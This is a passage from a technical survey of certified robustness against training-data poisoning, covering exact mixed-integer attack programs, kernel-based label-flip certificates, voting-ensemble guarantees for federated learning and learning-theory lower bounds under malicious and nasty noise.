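In the threshold example with $s = 0.5$, symmetry leaves only the thresholds from 0 to 0.4 to examine. Suppose the first attack tried is 0.4, with an accuracy loss of 3.6 points. For any threshold between $a$ and $b$, the loss is at most the loss at $a$ plus the share of test inputs between $a$ and $b$. This crude ceiling is enough to run the method by hand:

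| Thresholds | Ceiling on accuracy loss (points) | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 5.6 | split |
| 0 to 0.2 | 2.3 | discard |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 4.2 | split |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 2.3 | discard |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 3.8 | split again |

A group with a ceiling below 3.6 points cannot contain a better attack, so the method discards it without searching it. After two splits, the ceiling across all remaining groups has fallen from 5.6 to 3.8 points, and further splits can bring it as close to 3.6 as needed.

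The attack was optimal from the start, but only the ceiling proved this, since failing to find a better attack does not rule one out. The value of the best attack found is called the primal bound, and the ceiling is called the dual bound. A solver stops when the relative gap between them falls below a tolerance such as 0.01%. If time runs out first, both bounds are still valid, and the worst case may lie anywhere between them.

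### A training run as one program

The exact method of Sosnin and colleagues applies branch-and-bound to training itself. It uses a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Most of the whole-number variables here are switches that are either 0 or 1. The program has three parts:

1. Each training example has a switch that records whether the attacker altered it, and at most $n$ switches may be on.
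2. Equations reproduce every gradient step. With the hinge loss, an example affects a step only if the current model gets it wrong or nearly wrong, so each example needs another switch at each step.
3. Each test example has a switch for its predicted class, and the objective adds up the errors.

Unlike interval certificates, the single program encodes how the parameters depend on the data, so its optimum is the true worst case for the given seed, data order and test set. An altered example also keeps its place in the training order. The drawback is that the program is large even for a short training run. One of the experiments trains on 80 examples in batches of 20 for four passes, which is only 16 gradient steps but requires 320 switches for the hinge loss alone.

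The solver gets its upper bounds by letting switches take fractional values. Suppose a positive test example has a correct score of $z = 1$, and the only known limit on the scores is that none can exceed $U$. The program links the switch $p$ (1 for "positive") to the score by requiring $z \le Up$. If $p$ must be a whole number, it has to be 1. If it can be fractional, it can fall to $1/U$, which raises the error count for this example, $1 - p$, to $1 - 1/U$. This is 0.5 if $U = 2$ and 0.99 if $U = 100$. With loose limits on the scores, the relaxed program therefore counts almost every correct prediction as an error.

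Sosnin and colleagues tested only linear models and gave the solver an hour and eight processor threads for each problem. On Iris (80 training and 20 test flowers, four measurements each), the attacker could replace up to eight training examples with any others from a bounded range. Two changes tightened the limits on the test scores. The first solves smaller optimisation problems to find how far the scores can move, and the second keeps the clean examples separate from the eight substitutes, so that only the substitutes need wide ranges. Both made the upper bound on the attack's damage fall faster but barely changed the best attack found. A local search helped more with finding attacks. It changes which examples are poisoned, a few at a time, and retrains the model. It found strong attacks quickly, and the solver then needed far less time to prove optimality.

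On Halfmoons, a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents of points, the solver proved its attacks optimal for up to five flipped labels. With six or more, it reached the one-hour limit before its two bounds met. An attacker can choose five labels out of 100 in about 75 million ways, and ten in $1.7 \times 10^{13}$. At a million retrainings per second, checking every choice would take 75 seconds for five flips and 200 days for ten. Sosnin and colleagues report that exhaustive retraining can prove optimality for up to about four flips, so on this dataset branch-and-bound handled roughly one more flip than brute force.

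The method did much better than the earlier relaxations, which certified an accuracy of 0% in every setting in the paper. Sosnin and colleagues attribute the 0% to the small datasets, in which each altered example has a large weight. When their solver ran out of time, its upper bound was still valid and at least as tight as those of the relaxations.

The number of altered examples is a poor guide to how hard a problem is to solve. On Diabetes, a regression task with 320 training patients, the attacker could shift the target values of 50 patients by up to 0.5 each and tried to keep the training loss high throughout the run. The solver found the optimal attack, which makes the loss oscillate instead of settling. The 50 changes were probably manageable partly because neither the squared loss nor the attacker's objective, which doesn't count test errors, needs switches.

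The Halfmoons result is exact for the 40 test points, each worth 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. For new points from the same source, the one-sided margin at 95% confidence is 19 percentage points, so the optimum is weak evidence about accuracy on the underlying distribution.

### Logistic regression without the training steps

If the loss is strongly convex, training to convergence reaches the same minimum whatever the random seed. An optimisation program can then describe that minimum directly, without modelling the training steps. Costa and colleagues do this for logistic regression with a penalty $\lambda\|\beta\|^2$ on the weights $\beta$. The attacker adds false examples whose labels are fixed in advance, half in each class, and chooses their feature values between 0 and 1.

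At the minimum, the gradient is zero. A solver has trouble with this condition because it contains the sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that turns scores into probabilities, multiplied by the features the attacker chooses. Let $\theta$ be an example's score, with the sign set so that a positive value means a wrong prediction. Its loss is $\phi(\theta) = \log(1 + e^{\theta})$, and the sigmoid of $\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. For every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

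$$\phi(\theta) + \phi^*(\alpha) - \alpha\theta \ge 0, \qquad \phi^*(\alpha) = \alpha\log\alpha + (1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha),$$

with equality only if $\alpha$ is the sigmoid of $\theta$. The zero-gradient condition implies that the products $\alpha\theta$ add up to $-2\lambda\|\beta\|^2$ over all examples, clean and false. Requiring the sum of all the left-hand sides to be at most zero therefore gives a single convex constraint,

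$$\sum_i \big[\phi(\theta_i) + \phi^*(\alpha_i)\big] + 2\lambda\|\beta\|^2 \le 0.$$

This constraint requires a sum of non-negative terms to be at most zero, so every term must be zero and each $\alpha_i$ must equal the correct sigmoid value. The same substitution makes the attacker's objective concave. Defining new variables $h = \alpha x$, where $x$ holds the features of a false example, makes the zero-gradient condition linear.

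The only non-convex parts left are the products $\alpha_k\theta_k$ and $\beta_j h_{k,j}$ for the false examples. On the Spambase emails, there are still about 4,000 of these products when the false examples equal 5% of the training set. The solver replaces each product with linear inequalities that hold throughout the ranges of its two factors. On the banknote data, $\alpha_k$ ranges from 0 to 1 and $\theta_k$ roughly from −28 to 28. In the middle of these ranges the true product is 0, but the inequalities allow anything from −14 to 14. Halving both ranges divides this error by four, so branching helps, but it takes a long time with thousands of products.

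Costa and colleagues tested two versions of the direct formulation and two of the new one on eight datasets at four attack sizes, giving the solver an hour for each run. The solver did not prove an attack optimal in any of the 128 runs. The table shows the results for 5% false examples, with all losses measured on the clean training data. The last column is again the largest possible number of errors, calculated by dividing the new ceiling by 0.693.

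| Dataset | Loss under best attack | Ceiling, direct | Ceiling, reformulated | Gap left (%) | Training errors the new ceiling allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy (tumours) | 45.6 | 149.0 | 73.8 | 62.1 | 52% |
| Smarket (share index) | 262.0 | 273.1 | 272.9 | 4.2 | all |
| fgl (glass fragments) | 33.4 | 46.4 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 82% |
| College | 102.5 | 170.5 | 126.1 | 23.1 | 78% |
| OJ (brand choice) | 150.4 | 233.6 | 180.4 | 19.9 | 81% |
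| Banknote | 210.0 | 300.1 | 248.6 | 18.4 | 87% |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 52.9 | 76.9 | 62.5 | 18.3 | 85% |
| Spambase | 913.0 | 1,004.4 | 967.4 | 6.0 | all |

The figures for the direct formulation come from a formula that needs no optimisation, because an hour of solving never improved on them. The new formulation improved on them in every case, though hardly at all on Smarket. Its gap ranged from 4.2% to 78.3% over all attack sizes, compared with 4.2% to 227% for the direct formulation. Its advantage generally shrank as the attacks grew.

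A small gap need not mean a useful guarantee. Smarket has the smallest gap in the table, yet its ceiling allows every training example to be misclassified, while Biopsy has the largest gap and the strongest guarantee. Even Biopsy's guarantee is weak, since it allows errors on 52% of the training examples, whereas the attacks found by local search reduced test accuracy by an average of only 1.4 points. With 20% false examples, Biopsy is the only dataset whose ceiling excludes misclassifying every training example, and it still allows 94% errors. The program maximises training loss, not test error, so a limit on test accuracy would also need a further argument about new examples.

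The different versions usually ended with similar attacks, which suggests that most of the gap comes from the ceiling, although similar searches can all miss the same stronger attack. Narrowing the ranges further hardly helped the new formulation. Extra calculations cut the ranges of the clean examples' scores to 5–38% of their former width, but the difficult products involve only the false examples, whose $\alpha_k$ could still be almost anything from 0 to 1. The ceilings also depend on numerical tolerances, so they are not rigorous to the last digit.

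Discrete features add another difficulty. Costa and colleagues treat the tumour scores, which are whole numbers from 1 to 10, as continuous. The resulting upper bound still holds for every realistic attacker, but the best attack may use impossible values, so the damage it does may not be a valid lower bound for a realistic attacker. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) encodes each categorical feature exactly, using one 0/1 variable per category and requiring exactly one of them to be 1. The zero-gradient condition then contains products of three variables. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues prove bounds on the regression weights to help the solver, but according to Costa and colleagues, they could solve only toy examples to optimality and then turned to a heuristic.

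### Label flips and infinitely wide networks

Both factors in the remaining products of the logistic program are continuous. If an attacker can change only labels, one factor is a label, either 1 or −1, so linear inequalities can describe the product exactly. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) uses this to certify neural networks, assuming the networks are infinitely wide.

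The neural tangent kernel makes this possible. For two examples $i$ and $j$, it is

$$Q_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[\langle \nabla_\theta f(x_i), \nabla_\theta f(x_j)\rangle\big],$$

where $f$ is the network's output, $\theta$ now stands for its parameters again, and the average is over random initial parameters. It measures how much a gradient step on one example changes the output for the other. As a network gets wider, the kernel changes less and less during training. In the limit, a network trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on its last-layer weights makes the same predictions as a support vector machine with this kernel. For a test input $t$, the prediction is the sign of

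$$\sum_i y_i \alpha_i Q_{ti}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le C,$$

where $y_i$ are the training labels and $C$ caps the weight of each example. Training chooses the $\alpha_i$ by solving a convex problem, so its optimality conditions can replace the training run. The result is a mixed-integer linear program with three switches per labelled example. Because the kernel is an average over initial parameters, the certificate does not depend on one seed.

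Sabanayagam and colleagues compared checking each test point separately with using a joint calculation to find the single set of label flips that changes the most predictions. They tested both methods on networks that classify scientific papers linked by citations. One task had two classes and only 20 labelled papers. With four of those labels flipped, the separate checks certified no predictions for any network, while the joint calculation certified over 40% for every network. The joint calculation gives the exact maximum number of changed predictions, but this is only an upper bound on accuracy loss.

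For a standard graph convolutional network, the joint calculation certified 86% of predictions against one label flip, 56% against two and 47% against three. The certified share then levelled off for several architectures, and Sabanayagam and colleagues do not know why. Exhaustive enumeration looks manageable for this task, because 20 labels and two classes give only 4,845 ways to flip four labels and about a million labellings in all, although they describe it as infeasible beyond one or two flips. The program is more useful for larger problems, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of labels, and in practice it handles a few hundred.

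Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, avoid the exponential search by making $C$ very small. If

$$\max_i \sum_j |Q_{ij}| \le \frac{1}{C},$$

then raising any $\alpha_i$ never makes the training objective worse, whatever the labels are. Every $\alpha_i$ therefore ends up at its cap $C$, and the prediction becomes a vote in which training example $i$ has the fixed weight $Q_{ti}$. Suppose five examples contribute 3, 2, 2, 1 and −1 to the predicted class, a total of 7. Flipping the largest contribution reduces the total to 1, and flipping the next reduces it to −3, so changing the prediction takes two flips. The greedy attack failed on the learned index because each false key altered the effect of the others. Here the contributions do not interact, so flipping the largest first is always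 optimal.

This makes exact certificates for single predictions feasible on full image datasets. On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified some correct predictions against up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels. They also use the method inside ensembles. However, the CIFAR-10 network has only one hidden layer and no non-linear activation, and its inputs are features that another network learned from the images without labels. A very small $C$ also limits how closely the model can fit its data, which can lower clean accuracy, although Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that accuracy stays competitive.

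The output of a real network with finite width $w$ differs from that of the kernel model by at most a constant times $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$, with a probability that approaches 1 as $w$ grows. Ignoring the constant, this is 0.22 for a width of 1,000 and 0.014 for a width of a million. A certified prediction also holds for the real network if its margin exceeds this difference under every permitted attack. With a smaller margin it may not hold, so a certificate that is exact for the kernel model can be wrong for the real network.

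### Adding clients and rounds

All these programs describe one learner with one dataset. How they would extend to federated training has to be inferred from their structure, because no published result covers it.

It is easy to corrupt whole clients instead of individual examples, since one switch per client would determine which data the attacker may change. There are only 45 ways to choose two corrupted clients from ten, but each corrupted client controls all its own records. If each of the two holds ten records, and each record has two possible labels, there are about 47 million combinations of clients and labels. With 100 records each, there are more than $10^{61}$.

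Byzantine messages could be simpler to handle than false data, even though they give the attacker more power. Suppose the clients fit a linear model with the squared loss, the server averages their messages and every message has a size limit. The honest gradients are then linear in the parameters, up to a constant. This makes the final parameters linear in the corrupted messages for any number of rounds, so the program needs binary variables only for the choice of clients and the count of test errors. False features would bring back products of unknowns, because the corrupted gradients would multiply these features by the parameters.

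Robust aggregation removes this advantage. Computing a trimmed mean requires identifying the largest and smallest values for each parameter in each round. With ten clients, 1,000 parameters and 100 rounds, even one switch per value would mean a million switches. Local training adds gradient steps for every honest client, and these need further switches if the model uses hinge loss.

Adaptive messages don't help the attacker when the seed and the honest data are fixed, but they can when clients are selected at random. If the server picks two of ten clients in each round, five rounds have about 185 million possible selection histories. A corrupted client can respond differently to each history, so an exact program would need separate messages for all of them.

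A calculation that needs less computing would take a random sample of selection histories and solve for the worst case in each, as if the attacker knew that history in advance. Knowing future selections can only help the attacker, so the average of these worst cases over all histories is an upper bound on the expected accuracy loss from an attacker who learns each selection only as it happens. The sample estimates that average, with the usual sampling error.

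## Certified accuracy from votes among separately trained models

An exact program for federated training must track how each corrupted message changes the shared model. The server can instead divide the clients into groups, train a separate model in each group and have the models vote on every prediction. A corrupted client can then affect only its own group's model, whatever it sends and however long training lasts. Counting votes bounds test accuracy directly, without any bound on gradients, parameters or loss, and it works for neural networks.

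*Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves a guarantee of this kind for bagging, in which a single learner trains many models on random samples of its data. The guarantee covers a limited number of poisoned examples, but a corrupted client can poison as many of its own examples as it likes. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) therefore samples clients instead of examples, a method called ensemble federated learning. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds a version with disjoint groups of clients, which has a simpler proof.

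### Sixty votes to forty

Suppose 100 disjoint groups classify an image, and 60 vote "cat" and 40 vote "dog". With $m$ corrupted clients, the attacker can reach at most $m$ groups. In the worst case, all of these groups would have voted "cat" and now vote "dog", so "cat" loses $m$ votes and "dog" gains $m$. Nine corrupted clients reduce the vote to 51–49, and "cat" still wins. Ten produce a tie. FLCert resolves ties in favour of the label that comes first in a fixed list, so the prediction survives ten corrupted clients if "cat" comes before "dog" and nine otherwise. In general, the number it survives is

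$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{n_y - n_z - \tau}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $n_y$ and $n_z$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and $\tau$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

The proof requires every group without malicious clients to vote exactly as it would have without the attack. FLCert therefore fixes each group's random seed and assigns clients to groups by hashing their user IDs, which clients cannot change after registering.

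The certified accuracy at $m$ is the share of test examples that the ensemble labels correctly and for which $m^* \ge m$. It holds for any Byzantine attack by up to $m$ clients, but only on the measured test examples, so a claim about new examples needs a margin for sampling error. Cao and colleagues also computed certified accuracy on test inputs with a backdoor trigger and got similar values, because a small trigger rarely changes a clean model's prediction. This result covers only the triggers they tested.

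### Random subsets of clients

In the 2021 design, each model trains on $k$ clients drawn at random from all $n$, so the same client can contribute to several models. Let $p_y$ and $p_z$ be the shares of all $\binom{n}{k}$ possible models that vote for the winner and the runner-up. The only models that $m$ corrupted clients cannot touch are those trained entirely on the other $n-m$ clients. The prediction is therefore safe if

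$$p_y - p_z > 2\left(1 - \frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right).$$

If each model is trained on ten of 1,000 clients, 20 corrupted clients can affect 18.4% of the possible models, so the winning label needs a lead of more than 36.7 percentage points to be certified.

It is impractical to train all these models, since even 100 clients have about $1.73 \times 10^{13}$ subsets of ten. Cao and colleagues instead trained 500 models on random subsets, used their votes to compute a lower confidence limit on $p_y$, and assumed that every other vote goes to the runner-up. With a probability of at least 99.9% over the draw of subsets, the certified numbers are correct for all test examples at once. These numbers apply to the vote among all possible models, which can differ from the vote among the 500 sampled models when the result is close.

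Estimating $p_y$ from 500 models instead of every possible model weakens the certificate. Dividing the 0.1% risk of error among 10,000 test images leaves one in ten million for each. Even if all 500 models agree on an image, the lower limit on $p_y$ is then only 96.8%, which is enough to certify the prediction against 60 corrupted clients but not 61. In the experiment, certified accuracy reached zero at 61. If every possible model were used and all agreed, the prediction would be certified against 66.

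The method fails when it uses too few models. FLCert's random version used 20 models for CIFAR-10 and could not certify any prediction against a single corrupted client, because even a unanimous vote among 20 models gives a lower limit of about 45% on the winning label's true vote share, which is too low to establish a majority. Disjoint groups avoid this problem because their votes need no estimation.

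Random subsets have an advantage over disjoint ones when there are many models and many corrupted clients. If 270 of 1,000 clients are corrupt, they appear in 47% of all possible pairs of clients, but if the clients are split into 500 disjoint pairs, they could appear in 54% of them, one per pair. As this suggests, FLCert's random version certified more than the disjoint version at high levels of corruption, and less at low levels.

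### What the division costs

Both papers report a headline result for 1,000 clients and 500 models on the MNIST digits, with the training images spread evenly over the clients:

| | Ensemble federated learning | FLCert, disjoint groups |
|---|---|---|
| Clients per model | 10 | 2 on average |
| Training images per model | 600 | 120 on average |
| Corrupted clients | 20 | 100 |
| Certified accuracy | 88% | 81% |
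| Most corrupted clients a unanimous vote can survive | 60 | 250 |

Each model is trained on only a small part of the 60,000 images. Without an attack, ordinary federated averaging was more accurate than either ensemble. Increasing the number of groups in FLCert lowered clean accuracy further but let the ensemble tolerate more corrupted clients. In the 2021 design, larger subsets improved clean accuracy but made certified accuracy fall faster as corruption increased.

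Differences between clients' data reduce certified accuracy further. When half of each digit's images went to one tenth of the clients, FLCert's certified accuracy against 100 corrupted clients was at most 74%, no matter how long the groups trained.

Certified accuracy thus reflects both the damage an attack could do and the accuracy lost by dividing the clients. Suppose that, without an attack, federated averaging scores 97% and the ensemble scores 92%, and that the ensemble's certified accuracy is 81%. Dividing the clients lowers accuracy by five points even if every client is honest, and the certificate guarantees that an attack can lower it by at most 11 more.

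These guarantees do not cover ordinary federated averaging, which is a different algorithm. Both papers report that its certified accuracy is zero against one Byzantine client, because that client can choose the averaged model. Cao and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody knew whether any accuracy above zero could be certified for a single model trained with a robust aggregation rule.

Training need not require more resources. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, a group's model converged in fewer than 100 rounds, compared with roughly 1,000 for a model shared by all clients. With the same communication per client as ordinary training, FLCert reached a certified accuracy of 73% in the setting where its maximum was 74%. Prediction does require more resources, because the system has to store and query 500 models.

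FLCert with 200 groups was generally no more accurate under real attacks than a single shared model when few clients were corrupt, but it was more accurate when many were. Both were robust when they used FLTrust, the rule that uses the server's clean data.

### One attack has to serve the whole test set

The certified accuracies above count safe test examples one at a time, so like other such counts they can be too pessimistic. Suppose three groups classify three images into two classes:

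| Image | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | wrong |
| 2 | wrong | right | right |
| 3 | right | wrong | right |

For each of these images, a single corrupted client could flip the vote, so the certified accuracy is zero. But a client in group A can change the vote only on images 1 and 3, because group A is already wrong about image 2. The same reasoning applies to groups B and C. Any attack by a single client therefore leaves at least one image correctly classified, and the true worst-case accuracy is one third.

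*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) computes this joint worst case for bagging. Its integer program has a 0/1 variable for each training example and can find the largest number of correct predictions that one set of altered examples could change. Applied to FLCert, the program would have a variable for each client instead.

The problem is NP-hard, so for large test sets Chen and colleagues divide the examples into batches, solve each batch separately and add up the damage. The sum is still a valid upper bound on the total damage, and it gets tighter as the batches get larger. With one example per batch, the method reduces to the ordinary count. The figures of 88% and 81% come from that count, so the ensembles' true worst-case accuracy may be higher.

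### Groups with a better mix of data

Random grouping works badly when clients hold entirely different classes. If one group's model is trained only on classes 0 and 1 and another's only on classes 2 and 3, neither model learns to distinguish class 1 from class 2. An image of class 2 that resembles class 1 then gets one vote for each class.

*CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) deliberately puts clients with different data in the same group. Every client trains the initial model for one pass over its data, and the server sorts clients into types by their updates, then spreads each type across the groups. When clients had completely separate classes, this method tolerated nearly twice as many corrupted clients as random grouping on image classification tasks. On the milder MNIST split described above, Cao and colleagues reran FLCert with 50 sets of seeds and found that the choice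 of random groups made little difference.

However, CARVY-FL's certificate uses the same vote count as FLCert, which assumes that a corrupted client affects only its own group. In CARVY-FL, the server groups clients using the updates they send, so a false update could move honest clients between groups and change the votes of groups with no corrupted member. Nakada and colleagues compute the vote margins with honest clients only, and say that their experiments with real attacks only partially address adversarial placement. The certificate is sound for groups fixed in advance, but covering the whole procedure would require a proof that also bounds how much corrupted clients can change the grouping.

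### How much the vote count gives away

If a corrupted client can make its group's model output anything, no better guarantee is possible for a single prediction. This assumption is realistic for Byzantine clients in groups that use plain averaging. In the 60–40 example, an attacker who controls one client in each of eleven "cat" groups can change the vote to 49–51. Cao and colleagues prove the corresponding result for random subsets. If more clients are corrupted than the certificate allows, some training algorithm consistent with the same vote estimates produces a tie or a different prediction. The certificate is therefore tight for someone who knows only the votes.

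The true limit may be much better for a particular training algorithm or a weaker attacker. FLCert counts a group as lost if it contains even one corrupted client, including when the group combines its updates with a median. Replacing averaging with the median or the trimmed mean inside the groups therefore made little difference to certified accuracy. Krum lowered it because Krum keeps only one client's update, which makes the models less accurate. Cao and colleagues list as a limitation that their work doesn't use any knowledge of the training algorithm.

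Mohgaonkar and colleagues measured how much such knowledge can add for a single learner facing label flips. Their ensemble divides the training examples into disjoint parts and trains one model on each. The usual certificate assumes that one flipped label can change a model's vote. Their method, EnsembleCert, instead calculates how many flips each model can withstand, then finds the fewest total flips that could change enough votes to overturn the result.

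For example, suppose five models split 4–1 between two classes. An attacker has to change two votes, so the usual certificate covers one flip. If changing the four majority votes takes 30, 40, 50 and 60 flips respectively, changing any two takes at least 70, and the prediction is safe against 69. With more classes, the attacker can also move votes to or from classes other than the top two, but finding the combination that needs the fewest flips is still feasible because it reduces to a well-studied packing problem.

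On CIFAR-10, half of the correct predictions from an ensemble of ten strongly regularised models (models kept simple during training) were safe against at least 219 flips. A vote count for ten models can certify at most five. On MNIST, the corresponding figures for twelve models were 356 and six. The vote count therefore understated the typical guarantee by a factor of more than 40 on CIFAR-10 and nearly 60 on MNIST.

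The gap narrows as the parts get smaller, because a model trained on few examples is easier to change. The median fell to 173 flips on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, and to 82 flips on MNIST with 1,200 parts. With weak regularisation, a few flips could change even a model trained on a large part, so the new method added little and using more parts increased robustness.

Dividing the data can itself reduce the guarantee. On the digits 1 and 7, when there were enough flips to reduce the best ensemble's certified accuracy to zero, a single regression model trained on all the data still had a certified accuracy of close to 80%. These results come from the kernel model of infinitely wide networks. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also found a clear improvement over the vote count with ordinary linear models certified by parameter intervals, but they tested these only on CIFAR-10 and with the data divided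 into few parts.

How much of this would carry over to federated learning depends on how many records each client holds. Suppose 1,000 clients hold 50 labels each and train ten models. A certificate against 219 label flips covers four clients who falsify all their labels, fewer than the five a unanimous vote already covers. If 10,000 clients hold five labels each, the same certificate covers 43 clients, while the vote still covers only five. The figure of 43 would apply only to clients who falsify labels but otherwise follow the protocol. It would also require trustworthy input features. Mohgaonkar and colleagues obtained theirs from networks trained on the whole unlabelled dataset, which a federated server does not have.

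## Limits that no learning algorithm can beat

A certificate for a voting ensemble covers one way of training, and another way might guarantee more. A proof that nothing can do better has to cover all algorithms at once. Most of the tight results do this with two situations that need different answers but give the learner identical data. The learner behaves the same way in both, so it must be wrong in at least one. A simple example is Sangsiri and Tao's pair of loss functions, which the learner cannot tell apart when every reply is "zero slope".

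### One input with two possible labels

In the malicious noise model, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1985, each training example is clean with probability $1-r$, and with probability $r$ an adversary supplies any input with any label. The learner knows a class of candidate rules, one of which labels every clean example correctly.

Suppose two rules in the class agree everywhere except on a single input $x^*$, which has probability $r/(1-r)$. Clean examples make up a share $1-r$ of the data, so $x^*$ appears with its true label in a share

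$$(1-r)\cdot\frac{r}{1-r} = r$$

of the examples. The adversary spends its own share $r$ on showing $x^*$ with the other label. Whichever rule is true, the learner sees $x^*$ equally often with each label, and the rest of the data look the same too. Collecting more examples does not help.

For $r = 0.1$, $x^*$ has probability 11.1%. A classifier that gives $x^*$ a fixed label has an error of 11.1% in one of the two worlds. A classifier that flips a fresh coin whenever it meets $x^*$ has an error of 5.6% in both. No learner can guarantee less, because it predicts "positive" equally often in both worlds and its two error rates therefore add up to at least 11.1%. (A learner could also flip the coin once, during training, and keep the result. Its average error would be 5.6%, but half of its training runs would end with 11.1%.)

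These lower bounds are stated as test error. With enough clean data, a learner could get arbitrarily close to zero error, so the error under attack is also the accuracy lost to the attack.

Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that 11.1% is the exact limit for deterministic classifiers, apart from sampling error. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples, attains this limit. The true rule disagrees only with the adversary's examples, which are a share $r$ of the data. The chosen rule disagrees with no more examples than the true rule does, so it is wrong on at most $r/(1-r)$ of the clean examples.

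The limit for randomised classifiers took much longer to settle. In 1999 Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that no learner can achieve an error below half of $r/(1-r)$, but their learner needed an enormous sample to reach that limit. With a realistic sample, its error was six sevenths of $r/(1-r)$, or 9.5% for $r = 0.1$. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) closes the gap with a learner whose error exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$. It needs a number of examples proportional to $d/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. The learner mixes majority votes, each taken among seven rules. Blanc also proves that mixing single rules from the class is not enough in general.

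The difference between 11.1% and 5.6% arises because one input is so common. An input that common is plausible for records with a few categories but not for photographs. If the disputed 11.1% consists of many rare inputs, a deterministic classifier can label each one by coin toss in advance and get about half of them right in either world. Blanc shows that deterministic classifiers can match randomised ones when there are no such common inputs.

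### When the adversary sees the clean data first

Nasty noise, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced in 2002, gives the adversary more control. The adversary sees the whole clean dataset before choosing which share $r$ of the examples to replace, so it can remove correct examples as well as add false ones. The disputed input can now have probability $2r$, because the adversary only has to relabel half of its occurrences. At $r = 0.1$, the worst-case error is therefore at least 20% for a deterministic classifier and 10% for a randomised one.

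ERM attains the 20%, but for randomised classifiers nobody knew where between 10% and 20% the limit lay. According to Blanc, the answer depends on whether the learner knows how common each input is:

| Noise at rate 10% | Lowest error, deterministic | Lowest error, randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Nasty, input distribution unknown | 20% | 15% |
| Nasty, input distribution known | 20% | 10% |
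| Nasty, but restricted to labels | 20% | 10% |

An adversary that can delete examples can make a common input look rare. A learner that knows the input distribution can detect this, which helps explain the five-point difference. A clean sample of unlabelled inputs, somewhat larger than the labelled training set, gives the learner enough knowledge of the distribution to do so. A party that cannot trust its labels can therefore still benefit from trustworthy inputs.

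The limits in the table assume unlimited computing time. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) study fast algorithms in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*. If a learner has to work for every input distribution, the two kinds of noise are nearly equivalent, because any fast learner with error $\tau$ under malicious noise can be converted into one with error of about $\tau(1-r) + r$ under nasty noise. With $\tau$ = 5.6% and $r$ = 0.1, this gives 15%, the optimum in the table.

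The result is very different for a single known input distribution. Blanc and colleagues prove that for any ratio, say 1,000, there is a class of rules that fast algorithms can learn accurately under malicious noise at some rate, but cannot learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at a thousandth of that rate. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, as most of cryptography does. So 10% is the right limit for a learner with unlimited time, but a fast learner may do far worse. Blanc and colleagues leave open whether a learner with a fast way to carry out ERM can reach the 10% efficiently.

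### Attacks aimed at one test example

A targeted adversary sees one test example, then alters up to a share $\eta$ of the training set to cause a mistake on that example. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies the average error when every test example gets its own attack.

In the realisable case, where some rule in the class makes no mistakes, Hanneke and colleagues showed in 2022 that the lowest possible error is $d\eta$ up to a constant factor. The two-world argument explains the factor $d$. Take $d$ inputs that each have probability $2\eta$ and an unknown label. The adversary can relabel half the occurrences of only one of them, which leaves the learner to guess that input's label at random. If the adversary must choose the input before it knows which one the test will use, the error is $\eta$. If it knows the test input, it can choose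 that one, so the learner has to guess whichever of the $d$ inputs is tested, and the error is $d\eta$. For $d = 10$ and one altered example in a thousand, the error is 1% when the adversary knows the test input, compared with 0.1% when it doesn't.

In the agnostic case, the class may contain no perfect rule, so the learner is judged by its excess error over the best rule in the class. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the lowest possible excess error is of order $\sqrt{d\eta}$, up to logarithmic factors. For the same $d$ and $\eta$, this is 10%, ignoring constants.

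The square root already appears with a single input whose label is a biased coin toss. Let $\eta$ be 1%. A learner that does well on clean data should usually predict 0 if the coin shows 1 with probability 0.4, and usually predict 1 if that probability is 0.6. Suppose the learner's chance of predicting 1 rises from zero to certainty between these two values. The range contains ten steps of width 0.02, so the chance must rise by at least 0.1 in one of them. If the coin's true bias lies in the middle of that step, the adversary can shift the apparent bias to either end. Shifting it up when the test label is 0 and down when the test label is 1 lowers the learner's accuracy by at least four percentage points. A smaller $\eta$ gives more and narrower steps, about $1/\sqrt{\eta}$ of them, so the chance must rise by order $\sqrt{\eta}$ in at least one step.

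A deterministic learner has a much steeper rise, because its prediction jumps from 0 to 1. Suppose it is trained on 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and predicts whichever result was more common. The count of ones is nearly always within 200 of 5,000, so an adversary that can change 2% of the tosses can almost always make the wrong result more common. The learner is then wrong in nearly 100% of tests instead of the unavoidable 50%. Hanneke and colleagues proved that an adversary can do this to any deterministic learner. The learner by Chornomaz and colleagues avoids the jump by drawing its rule at random, with probabilities that fall exponentially as training errors increase. They also show how to build a learner with the same guarantee against an adversary that sees the random bits in advance.

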